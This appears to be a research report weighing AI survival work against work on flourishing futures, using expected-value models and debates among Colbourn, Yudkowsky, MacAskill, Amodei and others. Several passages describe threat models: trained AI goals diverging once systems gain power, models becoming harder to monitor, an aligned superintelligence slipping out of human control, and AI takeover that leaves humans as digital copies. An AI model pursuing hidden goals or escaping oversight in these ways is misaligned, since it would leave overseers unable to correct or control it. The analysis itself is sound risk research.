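In practice nobody can observe that a world is hopeless. People estimate that the chance of survival is very low, round it down to zero, and stop considering that world. But a low chance of survival doesn't show that effort is useless, since raising it from 1% to 2% might be as easy as raising it from 50% to 51%, or easier.

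If survival in the "hopeless" half of the starting case is actually 1%, a project that raises survival by one percentage point in middle worlds might also raise it by half a point there. That extra half point is worth 0.5 × 0.005 × 0.1, or 0.00025, which nearly doubles the value of survival work and lowers the ratio from 12 to about 6.5. If the probability of these nearly hopeless worlds then rises to 0.8, with the others shrinking in proportion, the ratio falls to about 2.8. The same shift left the ratio at 12 when the worlds were truly hopeless. A small error in calling worlds hopeless can therefore change the effect of bad news, because having more of these worlds favours survival work if effort can still improve their odds.

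If no one can align a superintelligence, people might still survive by not building one, which is what Colbourn wants a global moratorium to achieve. Failure to solve alignment therefore makes catastrophe unavoidable only if somebody is certain to build the AI anyway. In the model, a campaign that raised the chance of survival by one percentage point in the worlds where alignment fails would gain 0.0005, more than the alignment project gains in the middle worlds.

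Another easy mistake is to condition different options on different events. An advocate might say that a point of F is worth 0.01, which is true given survival, and compare it with the 0.0003 that survival work gains across all worlds. The ratio then seems to be 33 instead of 12. If the probability of hopeless worlds is 0.8, it seems to be 83, although the true ratio is still 12. The advocate has forgotten to multiply the value of flourishing work by the chance of survival, and the error grows as that chance falls. This may be why the lost-worlds argument feels more persuasive to people who are more pessimistic.

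### Setting aside the easy worlds

People who want to keep working on alignment can make the opposite mistake. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a conversation with an AI safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. Whenever he said so, other people asked whether he was really more than 99% sure, and whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the remaining 1%.

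The author agreed that 1% of something huge is still huge, but thought people should notice when their top priority has arguably become 100 times less important. In the three-world model, the survival project's value falls by the same factor. The project would add 0.001 if every world were a middle world, but 0.00001 if 99% of worlds were easy and 1% were middle worlds. The value of the flourishing project would almost double, from 0.005 to nearly 0.01, because humanity would be much more likely to survive. The flourishing project would go from 5 times as valuable as the survival project to almost 1,000 times as valuable.

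The researcher's friends were asking him to set aside the worlds where alignment is easy. That would be fine if he were choosing between two alignment projects, because neither makes a difference in those worlds. But it would be a mistake if he were choosing between alignment and other work, because much of the other work is useful in exactly those worlds. The author's examples were how society can use powerful AI responsibly, how to keep it secure, and how to avoid torturing sentient AIs on a large scale.

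A commenter objected that alignment by default is a minority opinion, and that well-informed people collectively don't know how hard the problem is. The author accepted this. A person might privately feel more than 99% sure, but should be much less sure after taking other people's views into account. The author advised spreading bets across different possible worlds, with a solid share on alignment by default. A single researcher has no obvious reason to split their time like this, since one option will probably be best on the margin. The advice makes more sense for a whole community, where the thousandth person on a project usually adds less than the tenth.

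The author also applies a version of the lost-worlds argument to the choice between ways of surviving. The author considers worlds "pretty doomed" if powerful AI arrives soon, improves very quickly once it arrives, and isn't aligned by default. In the author's view, people who focus on those worlds are drawn to plans that have serious drawbacks and make them bad collaborators. The author's example is the idea that a single safe and clever project should win the race to build advanced AI, which the author blames for the creation of OpenAI. If any of the three conditions is false, the author suspects that more cooperative plans do better and cause less damage when they fail.

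This seems a better use of the argument than abandoning survival work. Suppose the doomed combination has a probability of 50%, and a desperate plan raises the chance of survival by one percentage point there but lowers it by two points everywhere else. The plan then lowers the overall chance of survival by half a point. Someone who considered only the doomed worlds would support it anyway, because they would miss the loss in the others. If the plan instead gained three points in the doomed worlds, it would raise the overall chance by half a point.

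### Global health as an alternative

Forum user Christopher Clay drew a different lesson from Manheim's question. He said that if AI safety is doomed to fail, there is little value in concentrating on good outcomes that won't happen when there are excellent ways to improve people's health today. He added that improving health might also help at least part of humanity to have a positive future.

Manheim replied that this logic didn't work. If AI safety work fails and humans go extinct, that work brings no benefit, but the people a health programme saves also die soon afterwards, so the programme is worth less too. Manheim admitted that to show this properly he would need to work through an example and argue about the exact values. Clay said he had changed his mind.

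Clay may have given in too soon. Take a health programme that saves a child who would otherwise live another 60 years, and suppose that any AI catastrophe comes in 10 years. With the model's 35% chance of survival, the programme provides

0.35 × 60 + 0.65 × 10 = 27.5

expected years of life. Manheim is right that this is far below 60. But if hopeless worlds rise to 0.8 and survival falls to 14%, the figure only drops to 17 years, a fall of 38%, while survival work and flourishing work both lose 60% of their value. Global health therefore becomes more attractive relative to both. If doom were certain, it would still provide 10 years of life, and the other two would provide nothing.

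Global health, like the party in the student's choice, does some good in the hopeless worlds, so those worlds still affect the comparison when it is one of the options. A longtermist could reply that the future is so large that even a small chance of affecting it outweighs the extra years, but Manheim's reply didn't depend on that claim about the size of the stakes. For someone who gives more weight to people alive now, growing confidence that alignment is hopeless is a reason to do something useful in the time left.

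### Yudkowsky's warning

On April Fools' Day 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long among the most pessimistic people in AI safety, published a post announcing a strategy of "Death with Dignity". *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply by a writer using the name landfish, treats most of the post as serious because landfish had heard Yudkowsky make nearly all the same claims at other times.

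Yudkowsky thought humanity was very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody had a plan that could plausibly work. He still suggested that people try to raise the log-odds of survival, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that humanity survives and the chance that it doesn't. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% roughly doubles the odds, even though both figures round to 0%. One commenter on landfish's reply said this finer scale might help people compare plans. If they only ask whether each plan would save humanity, the answer is always no, and they can't tell the better plans from the worse ones.

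Yudkowsky also warned against assuming that a clever scheme for saving the world will succeed when there are strong arguments that it won't. People might defend this assumption by saying that if those arguments are right, everyone is dead anyway. Yudkowsky answered that this means planning for an imaginary world that is easier to save than the real one.

This resembles the lost-worlds argument, which legitimately ignores worlds where nothing anyone does makes a difference. The schemer instead ignores worlds where one particular scheme fails, even though somebody else's plan might have worked in many of them. Yudkowsky thought that if humanity survived, it would probably be because something turned out better than expected and people who had faced the facts were ready to use it. Resources spent on a bad scheme aren't available to prepare for such an opportunity, and he thought bad schemes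 usually did active harm as well.

He had a further worry, which was that people don't stop at one convenient assumption. They meet another unpleasant fact, say that they're doomed if it is true, and assume that it's false too. Suppose each assumption has a 30% chance of being true, and that they are independent. The chance that all of them hold falls quickly:

| Assumptions | Chance that all are true |
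|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 0.81% |
| 5 | 0.24% |

After five assumptions, the plan is designed for a world that has about a 1 in 400 chance of being real. For example, the plan might gain 10 units of value in that world and nothing in any other, while a less ambitious plan would gain 0.1 units in every world. The ambitious plan then looks 100 times better in the assumed world, but its expected gain across all worlds is only about 0.024 units, so the less ambitious plan is about four times better overall.

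Yudkowsky said that even if there were a good argument for betting everything on an improbable assumption, a person could make only one such assumption, ever. A commenter who recalled the rule found it plausible but was slightly confused about the philosophy behind it. In probability theory, you can condition on any number of assumptions if you multiply by all their probabilities at the end. The rule makes sense as a precaution, because Yudkowsky thought people who reason like this usually don't notice each assumption they make, let alone count them.

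Advocates of flourishing can run into this problem. A proposal for the use of distant galaxies might assume that alignment succeeds, that no small group seizes power, that the people in charge want moral advice, and that whatever they decide will last. Each assumption may be reasonable. The SF model accounts for the probability of the first through S, but an estimate of how much the proposal raises F has to account for the probability of the others.

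Landfish agreed with Yudkowsky about strategy but found talk of dying demotivating, and suggested "play to your outs" instead, a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly can't win by limiting the damage, so they should work out which cards could still save them, their "outs", and play as if one of those cards is coming.

Landfish distinguished unlikely things that are comfortable to assume from things that must work if humanity is to avoid extinction, so that this would not be read as an invitation to make convenient assumptions. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and landfish thought it was legitimate to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely to come together in time.

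The distinction holds if each requirement really is necessary. Suppose survival requires three independent successes, each with a 10% chance, so the overall chance is 0.1%. A team working on one of them can ignore the worlds where either of the others fails, because its work makes no difference there. If it doubles its own chance of success to 20%, it raises the chance of survival by 10 points in the worlds where the other two succeed, but by only 0.1 points overall. The 10-point figure is useful for choosing between ways of doing that part of the plan, but the team has to use the 0.1-point figure to compare its work with something outside the plan, such as a moratorium or flourishing work. If all three teams doubled their chances, each could claim a 10-point gain, but together they would have raised the chance of survival from 0.1% to only 0.8%.

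Several commenters thought the card game was a misleading analogy, because a *Magic* player can often work out every card that would help. One warned readers not to assume that a supposed out is real, or that the outs they know about are a large share of the total. People usually overlook the possibility that someone else will find another solution, rather than rule it out, and then a reckless plan looks rational because it seems to be the only one. The same commenter pointed out that it is much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so even a few people who drew the wrong lesson could outweigh many who drew the right one. Landfish granted the concern, but thought people attracted to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out.

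Another commenter noted that one of your outs might be that the next few turns go less badly than you expect, in which case ordinary sensible play is better than almost any gamble on a particular card. The equivalent for AI is that alignment may be easier than the pessimists think, or progress slower. A pessimist who considers only the world where a desperate plan works ignores these worlds, which may hold most of the remaining chance of survival.

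## The case for survival first when catastrophe is likely

Greg Colbourn is as pessimistic as anyone who makes the lost-worlds argument, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks AI will probably kill everyone within years, and that people should therefore do everything they can to prevent it.

### Colbourn's position

In *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, Colbourn (2023) predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at practically any mental task, would arrive within five years. He argued that once AI could do the work of the best AI engineers, it could speed up its own development and soon become superintelligent. Given AGI, he put p(doom), the probability of an existential catastrophe (which he takes to mean human extinction), at about 90%.

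His reason was that four problems remain unsolved: giving an AI the right goals, getting it to adopt them, preventing people from misusing it, and coordinating the many people and AI systems involved. He thought that with a superintelligence, even the smallest flaw in any of the four solutions would cause a catastrophe, so all of them would have to be perfect, and nobody has shown that this is possible even in theory.

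At Tremlett's symposium, Colbourn asked how a less intelligent species could control a more intelligent one indefinitely, since none ever has. David Manheim replied that people could perhaps control an AI only slightly more intelligent than themselves if they had more resources and tried hard enough, though they are hardly trying now. Colbourn granted this but doubted that AI would remain only slightly more intelligent. By then he put the chance of superintelligence within five years at over 70% and the chance of death if it arrives at about 90%. Together, these estimates imply at least a 63% chance of dying from a superintelligence built by about 2030.

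In *AI Risk timelines*, Colbourn (2026) later argued that campaigners should set their deadline at the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, rather than a 50% chance. A treaty that takes effect on the 50% date has a 50% chance of being too late. On his reading of public forecasts, the 10% date was 2026 itself. A Forum user called fergusq objected that some of these forecasts count a system as AGI if it passes tests such as a maths exam and an old video game, which wouldn't make it dangerous. Colbourn conceded that he had left out a step, and added that such a system could automate AI research. This didn't satisfy fergusq, because none of the tests measures research ability. The objection casts doubt on Colbourn's date but not on his 90% figure.

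Colbourn wants an indefinite global stop to the development of the most capable AI, which could begin in one country or with partial rules. Development would resume, slowly and with testing, once practically all experts agreed that it was safe, or once the world's people gave it a democratic mandate. He guesses that people might give that mandate even if experts still put the risk at 1% or 10%. To enforce the stop, he proposes controls on computing hardware, similar to those on enriched uranium, and a taboo like the one against cloning humans.

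One commenter, evhub, put the chance of doom at around 80% but considered a global stop basically unworkable. He preferred that governments require each developer to meet safety conditions as its systems become more capable. So two people can agree almost completely about the danger, and that survival comes first, but support different ways of trying to secure it.

### Pessimism without resignation

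Colbourn's 90% figure assumes that nobody enforces a moratorium. In *Greg Colbourn's Shortform*, he reported giving $180,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns for a moratorium, and wrote that the success of such efforts was pretty much the only way people would survive the next five to ten years. In later comments, he called an international ban the one solution that might prevent the end of the world. He also said he had left effective altruism over its opposition to a pause and its support for the AI company Anthropic.

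In the terms of the lost-worlds argument, he thinks alignment is close to hopeless but survival isn't. For example, suppose the chance of survival is 10% without a moratorium and 90% with one, and the chance of getting one is 5%. (Only the 10% is Colbourn's figure.) The overall chance of survival is

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%

A campaign that raised the chance of a moratorium from 5% to 6% would raise the chance of survival to 14.8%. If F is 10%, raising it to about 10.6% would do as much good. Neither gain is obviously out of reach, and in both cases the chance of losing the world stays above 85%.

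Colbourn argued that if extinction is both likely and close, work on humanity's long-term direction probably won't have time to produce results. But the SF model already accounts for worlds where everyone dies first, and in worlds where humanity survives because AI arrives late, a flourishing project has time to finish. Lack of time is a further reason against such a project only if superintelligence could arrive early, leave people alive, and determine the future before the project is finished.

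### Wanting to live

Colbourn also gave reasons that don't depend on calculations about the long-term future. When Manheim asked whether the case for positive futures rests on conditional value, Colbourn said that it largely does, and that this was very unsatisfactory from the simple moral perspective of wanting himself, his friends and his family to survive. He preferred getting humanity out of danger and working out the other issues later to betting on a long shot because it currently seems to have higher expected value. Whether those issues can wait is a separate dispute.

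Colbourn is making two objections. If advocates of flourishing have ignored the worlds where people die, correcting that mistake might change their answer. But he would still object if they had counted those worlds properly and flourishing still had higher expected value, because the bet risks his life and the lives of people he loves. He told the symposium that a philosophical justification for such a risk doesn't help when the danger has become "so viscerally real".

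He also objects on grounds of consent. In 2023 he wrote that many people who work on AI would accept a substantial risk of death for a chance at utopia, but that it is outrageous to force that gamble on everybody else. He estimated that even a 10% chance of doom would mean about a billion deaths in expectation (nearer 800 million on a population of 8 billion). Because consent matters to him, he would let a global majority take a risk that he wouldn't let companies take.

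John favors flourishing work in theory, but he told Colbourn that in practice he spends more resources on reducing extinction risk, partly because "I'd really prefer not to die in my 30s". Colbourn said he felt the same about his 40s. John compared himself to an effective altruist who takes time away from preventing extinction to care for family, and so treats a few relatives as mattering as much as an astronomical number of strangers. He admitted that his practice doesn't match his moral values.

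Manheim thought John had made this sound worse than it is. He said that effective altruism isn't utilitarianism, and that someone who gives it the customary 10% of their income or other resources doesn't have to justify how they use the other 90%. If John pays for his own survival out of that 90%, his behaviour doesn't conflict with his theory, but his spending then isn't evidence that survival work does the most good. John also funds work on the moral standing of digital minds, which is closer to what his theory recommends.

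Someone can care especially about people alive now and still use expected value, because that concern can change which outcomes count as good. Lukas Gloor, another participant in Tremlett's discussion, pointed out that many people have life goals that don't need many resources. A peaceful and prosperous civilisation confined to our solar system would give them most of what they want for themselves and their families, even if it left the other stars unused. Suppose that, measured only by the interests of people now alive, the average surviving future is worth 90% of the best one. With a 10% chance of survival, survival is then the bigger problem by a factor of 81, whereas the two problems were equal when F was 10%. Someone who gives people alive now most of the weight therefore has a strong case for survival first, whether or not they think the far future will go well by default.

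Not everyone who worries about AI has personal reasons as strong as Colbourn's. Marcus Abramovitch, a Forum user who put the chance of doom given AGI at no more than 10%, still ranked AI risk among the most important things to work on. Colbourn replied that ranking it that highly is different from thinking your life depends on reducing it.

### Planning for a survival that was unlikely

A strict longtermist would set the personal reasons aside and count only the distant future. The LessWrong post on flourishing when survival is unlikely concludes that survival still comes first on that view.

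The post first compares the most that each kind of work could achieve. It claims that if existential risk is 20%, even the best survival project can multiply the expected value of the future by only 1.2, whereas a flourishing project might multiply it by 5 or 5,000. The 1.2 should be 1.25, because under the SF model in Forethought's *Better Futures*, raising survival from 80% to 100% multiplies the value of the future by 1 ÷ 0.8. If the risk is 99%, a perfect survival project multiplies that value by 100, and a flourishing project can match that only if F starts at 1% or less.

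A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a LessWrong post that introduces MacAskill's series, objected that the series treats the chance of survival as already close to its maximum, and thought nobody who looks at AI in detail could put the chance of disaster below 10%. The objection is a good reason to doubt that survival work has little left to gain, but MacAskill's argument about scale depends only on S being greater than F.

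The LessWrong author accepts that the argument about scale could hold even at 99% risk, but objects that it leaves out what the surviving worlds would be like. Work on flourishing helps only in worlds where humanity survives. If survival is likely, those worlds follow roughly the path people expect, but if it is unlikely, something strange has probably happened in them. A small group may have used AI to seize power, terrorists may have attacked enough data centres to halt AI development, or civilisation may have collapsed and lost most of its knowledge.

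Survival work doesn't lose value in the same way. It makes a difference in worlds where humanity would otherwise have died out, which to a pessimist are the ordinary ones and the easiest to understand. So as the risk rises, flourishing work loses more value than the falling chance of survival alone would explain. The author gives three reasons, each of which would make F-raising projects achieve less even if humanity survived.

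One difficulty is that strange worlds are hard to reason about. If scientists learned to run copies of human brains on computers by 2030, for example, earlier economic trends would be a poor guide to what came next. Conditioning on survival can also change moral beliefs. In the author's example, someone is unsure whether animals have as much moral weight as humans and whether people can build machines as smart as humans. Both beliefs depend partly on whether humans are special. If they are, animals probably matter less, and human-level machines are probably harder to build. Humanity is also much more likely to survive if nobody can build such machines, so conditioning on survival lowers this person's credence that animals matter equally from 59% to 34%.

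Invented inputs that reproduce both figures illustrate this. Suppose there is a 30% chance that humans are special. Animals have a 10% chance of mattering equally if humans are special and an 80% chance if they aren't. The chance that human-level machines are possible is 60% if humans are special and 95% if they aren't. Humanity has a 5% chance of surviving if the machines are possible and is certain to survive otherwise.

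| Humans special? | Human-level machines possible? | Probability | Chance of survival | Probability of this case and survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 5% | 0.9% |
| Yes | No | 12% | 100% | 12% |
| No | Yes | 66.5% | 5% | 3.3% |
| No | No | 3.5% | 100% | 3.5% |
| Total | | 100% | | 19.7% |

Before conditioning on survival, the chance that animals matter equally is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 80%, or 59%. The overall chance of survival is 19.7%, and worlds where humans are special account for 12.9 percentage points of that, or 65%. Among surviving worlds, the chance that animals matter equally is therefore about 0.65 × 10% + 0.35 × 80%, or 34%.

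This person has learned nothing new about animals, so they should still use 59% when deciding whether to help animals today. They should use 34% only for projects that depend on humanity surviving, such as protecting animals in a spacefaring civilisation. The example also doesn't work for anyone who is sure that human-level machines are possible, which includes Colbourn and most people who expect superintelligence soon. With the same inputs, such a person would have a credence of 65% in animals mattering equally, and conditioning on survival wouldn't change it, because survival would not be evidence about whether humans are special.

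Colbourn's own beliefs illustrate this better. In a footnote to his 2023 post, he wrote that his remaining 10% chance of being fine came almost entirely from exotic possibilities that he didn't think anyone could rely on, such as that we live in a simulation or that there are objective moral truths. If AI spared humanity because it discovered such truths and acted on them, it might also create an excellent future on its own, and flourishing work would add little. Someone with Colbourn's views who planned for survival without a moratorium would have to plan mainly for worlds like these.

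The author also argues that strange worlds differ from one another, so a project that helps in one may do harm in another. Suppose governments would fail to prevent extinction if they behaved as sensibly as people expect. Humanity might then survive because governments behaved much better, by heeding early warnings about AI, or much worse, by starting a nuclear war over something trivial, which happened to stop AI development. Shifting power from AI companies to governments would probably improve the future in the first case and worsen it in the second. If it raised F by two percentage points in the first case and lowered F by two in the second, and the first case made up 60% of surviving worlds, the average gain would be only 0.4 points. People would also disagree more about whether to shift power at all, since a small change in their estimates could reverse the answer.

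To support the claim that survival is varied when it is unlikely, the author imagines a map on which each point is a possible world and the likeliest worlds are near the centre. Markers for extinction and survival are scattered at random, and each world has the outcome shown by its nearest marker. If most of the likely worlds are nearest to extinction markers, the surviving worlds tend to lie in separate pockets that may be far apart.

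This depends on having several pockets. If there were only one, surviving worlds would resemble each other, however unlikely they were. Colbourn's view is close to this because, apart from his exotic possibilities, he sees a moratorium as the only reasonable hope. Worlds saved by a moratorium would have a working international agreement, strict limits on computing power and no superintelligence for some time. An advocate of flourishing who shared his pessimism could plan for that kind of world without considering coups and collapses.

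The last of the three problems is that an upheaval which saves humanity may also undo earlier work to improve the future. If current AI policy is on course to cause extinction and humanity survives anyway, something probably disrupted that policy. A law protecting digital minds, for instance, might not outlast a coup, even one that prevented a catastrophe. The loss would depend on the kind of work and upheaval. Research on what makes a good future would probably survive an attack on data centres, but not a collapse that destroyed most human knowledge.

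### Survival by a stroke of luck

The paper mentions an exception to these arguments. Suppose humanity's survival depends entirely on the random numbers one AI model starts with before training, and there is only a 1% chance that they are good. Survival is very unlikely, but the surviving worlds are just like the others except for one lucky draw. These worlds resemble each other, people can reason about them as usual, and no upheaval has undone anyone's work.

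None of the three problems arises in this exception, so a low chance of survival isn't enough to cause them. The exception even counts against survival work, because alignment research can't improve a random draw, and only preventing or changing the training run would raise the chance of survival.

The author expects globally strange worlds to outnumber locally lucky ones on most people's views, but doesn't show that they do. As the author says, which surviving worlds are likely depends on why a person is pessimistic. A pessimist might think alignment is probably too hard but allow a 10% chance that it turns out to be easy. In that case, the world would look ordinary until superintelligence arrived, and a single technical fact would explain why everyone was still alive. For pessimists who blame governments or competition between companies, survival is more likely to require an upheaval.

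A commenter on the post suggested another possible world, in which AI takes over permanently but lets humans live on as digital copies with the equivalent of one server rack. That world might not require much luck, but it would still be an existential catastrophe, so it doesn't count as an ordinary world that avoids one.

Most pessimists probably expect some of each. Suppose the chance of survival is 10%, with six percentage points from alignment turning out easy and four from various upheavals. If a project raises F by five percentage points in worlds where alignment is easy and achieves nothing in the others, it gains 0.06 × 0.05, or 0.003, which is 60% of the 0.005 it would gain if it worked in all surviving worlds.

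Whether that is enough depends on the level of risk and on how much better the best future is than the average future in which humanity survives. The table shows what fraction of its usual effect work on flourishing must keep to do as much good as work on survival, assuming the same effort would otherwise solve the same share of either problem.

| Best future compared with the average surviving future | At 90% risk | At 99% risk |
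|---|---|---|
| 10 times as good | 100% | 1,100% (impossible) |
| 300 times as good | 3% | 33% |
| 1,000 times as good | 0.9% | 10% |

The author concludes that people shouldn't focus on flourishing when survival is unlikely, even if the best futures are hundreds of times better than middling ones. This conclusion is plausible at 99% risk. With a factor of 300, the three problems would have to remove two-thirds of the effect of flourishing work, which they could easily do if survivors mostly owed their lives to coups and collapses. At 90% risk they would have to remove 97%, and the author gives no estimate that would support such a large reduction. The author planned a second post on ways around the three problems, but said in advance that none of these was attractive.

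Colbourn and John could accept the same 90% risk and the same three problems and still disagree. With MacAskill's F of 10%, survival work and flourishing work are equally valuable at that risk before accounting for strange worlds, so survival work comes out ahead if flourishing work loses even a little of its effect in those worlds. With the factor of 1,000 that John proposed to Colbourn, flourishing work would stay ahead after losing 99% of its effect.

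## How hard alignment is, and whether effort changes the outcome

In the three-world model, the choice between alignment work and flourishing work depends on the ratio of easy worlds to middle worlds. Few published estimates of AI risk include this ratio. Most give only the overall chance of catastrophe, which combines the hopeless worlds with the middle worlds that people fail to save.

### Estimates of existential risk

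In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and the chance of one from unaligned AI at 1 in 10. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an outstanding record) gave 0.38%. Both sets of estimates were made before ChatGPT was released.

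*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The organisers randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of a question about catastrophe, and each version had a median answer of 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one version, which concerned the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That outcome is close to what this report means by failing to survive. The 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

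The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has newer estimates of a different event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert's answer depended on how fast AI progresses:

| Progress by 2030 | Risk by 2030 | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is only a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
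| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These aren't estimates of S, because a takeover that killed few people wouldn't count and a disaster that killed a billion would count even if humanity later recovered.

Individual estimates vary far more than the medians suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists prominent AI researchers' probabilities of "doom" from AI, including below 0.01% (Yann LeCun), 10–20% (Geoffrey Hinton), 46% (Paul Christiano) and 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy). Some of the spread comes from definitions, since "doom" can mean extinction, disempowerment or any existential catastrophe. The estimates also depend heavily on assumptions about how hard alignment is and how institutions will respond, which a single number doesn't show.

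### What a 50% estimate leaves open

In the three-world model, two people can give the same chance of catastrophe and still disagree about whether effort matters. If both say 50%, one may think half of all worlds are hopeless and half are easy, while the other may think all of them are middle worlds.

Researchers could tell these people apart by asking each for the chance of catastrophe if nobody made any further effort, and the chance if people did everything they realistically could. The first person would answer 50% both times. The second might answer 80% and 20%, which would mean they think effort could lower the risk by at most 60 percentage points.

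Existing surveys don't do this, and it isn't always clear which of the two numbers people have given. Ord said his estimate allowed for humanity taking the risks more seriously, and would have been substantially higher under business as usual. By contrast, *Views on AI Existential Risk* reports on a Harvard event whose organisers added the word "unimpeded" to the 2023 question. Their audience gave a mean of 50.5% before the event. The gap between that and the researchers' 16.2% doesn't measure the value of effort, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, picked from ranges instead of giving an exact figure, and answered more than two years later. The difference would have been informative if the organisers had asked the same people both versions of the question.

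In the Forecasting Research Institute's two scenarios, the median expert puts the risk by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Governments and companies have some influence over the pace, but slowing it down would probably reduce the risk by less than eight percentage points. Progress might be slow because powerful AI is hard to build. If it is easy to build, a law that imposed the same pace might not make the world as safe.

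### The argument that present methods are hopeless

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make the best-known case for hopelessness in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system behaves well by some measure, but nobody chooses the goals that produce the behaviour. Many goals could produce the same behaviour during training, then lead to different behaviour once the system has more options. Humans, for example, evolved a taste for sugar because it led them to calories, and then invented sweeteners with no calories.

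The other half of the argument is that engineers can learn from failures in systems too weak to do lasting harm, but the methods they develop must eventually work, the first time, on a system that could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to problems such as launching a space probe, where nobody can make repairs afterwards.

Evidence from OpenAI gives some support to the idea that new systems can differ abruptly from the ones people tested. The company tracks perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). In The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year. After it moved to a model that scored about 0.76 on a logarithmic scale, it began getting answers to long-standing questions one after another. Pachocki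 expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. In the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky comments that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

This shows that abilities can arrive without warning, but not that goals change when they do. A model that suddenly becomes good at mathematics may still have the same goals as before. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also depends on the claim that training leaves dangerous differences in goals that become visible only when a system is powerful. No experiment on weaker systems can directly confirm or refute that claim.

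Their conclusion also covers only AI built with anything like present methods and understanding, so people could still survive by not building it, as on Colbourn's view. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that governments prevent anyone from building it, and says that all relevant companies and governments would have to coordinate to do this.

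### The argument that alignment is easy

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, argued the opposite in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They pointed out that developers can read and change every number inside a model, and can test it in any situation as often as they like. Parents and employers have far less control over people, who mostly turn out decent anyway. Belrose and Pope also argued that human values appear throughout the text that models learn from, so a model should pick up those values early, before it can deceive anyone.

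Access to the numbers helps less if people can't interpret them. OpenAI has reported that its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Developers might therefore be unable to tell that alignment is easy, even if it is. This doesn't refute Belrose and Pope, since a model could be hard to monitor and still have good values.

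Easy alignment might not guarantee survival either. In OpenAI's November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future*, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit, part of their reason is that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. The three-world model set the chance of survival in easy worlds at 100%. If it were 90%, work on keeping humans in control could still raise it by up to 10 percentage points, even though alignment research could not raise it at all.

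### The argument for a middle world

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

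This is a strong claim about the shares of the three worlds. *An International Agreement* quotes Amodei as putting the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%. If the right choices could reduce that to 1% (an invented figure), hopeless worlds would make up at most 1% of the total, and the other 9 to 24 points would be in middle worlds. Someone who believes this is far more optimistic than Colbourn but still has a strong reason to do survival work.

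In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Thezvi accepts that carelessness could make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but he doubts that running a company well, with moderate caution, would be enough for superintelligence. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees with Amodei more specifically. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he says that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Since the United States is nowhere near that many years ahead of China, he thinks international coordination is probably necessary.

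Lifland and Amodei both believe in middle worlds, where effort changes the outcome, but they disagree about which efforts work. If Lifland is right, a company that does everything Amodei recommends may still fail, and the most useful survival work is making an international agreement more likely.

### How evidence changes the comparison

A piece of evidence favours easy worlds over middle ones only if it is more likely to turn up in an easy world. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The new ratio of easy to middle worlds is the old ratio multiplied by

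(chance of the evidence in easy worlds) ÷ (chance of the evidence in middle worlds)

In the model's starting case, easy worlds had a probability of 0.2 and middle worlds 0.3, a ratio of 0.67, and flourishing work was about 12 times as valuable as survival work. Evidence that is half as likely in easy worlds as in middle ones would reduce the ratio to 0.33 and the advantage of flourishing work to about 8. Evidence that is equally likely in both leaves the advantage where it was, even if it makes hopeless worlds much less probable. (This holds the chance of survival in middle worlds fixed at 50%.)

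Much of what people cite as good or bad news about AI safety is evidence about how likely we are to be in a hopeless world, where alignment fails whatever we do. This evidence matters for anyone considering a moratorium, global health or work on better AI futures, but it has little bearing on whether the next researcher should work on alignment or on flourishing.

### Ten failures that AI agents could fix

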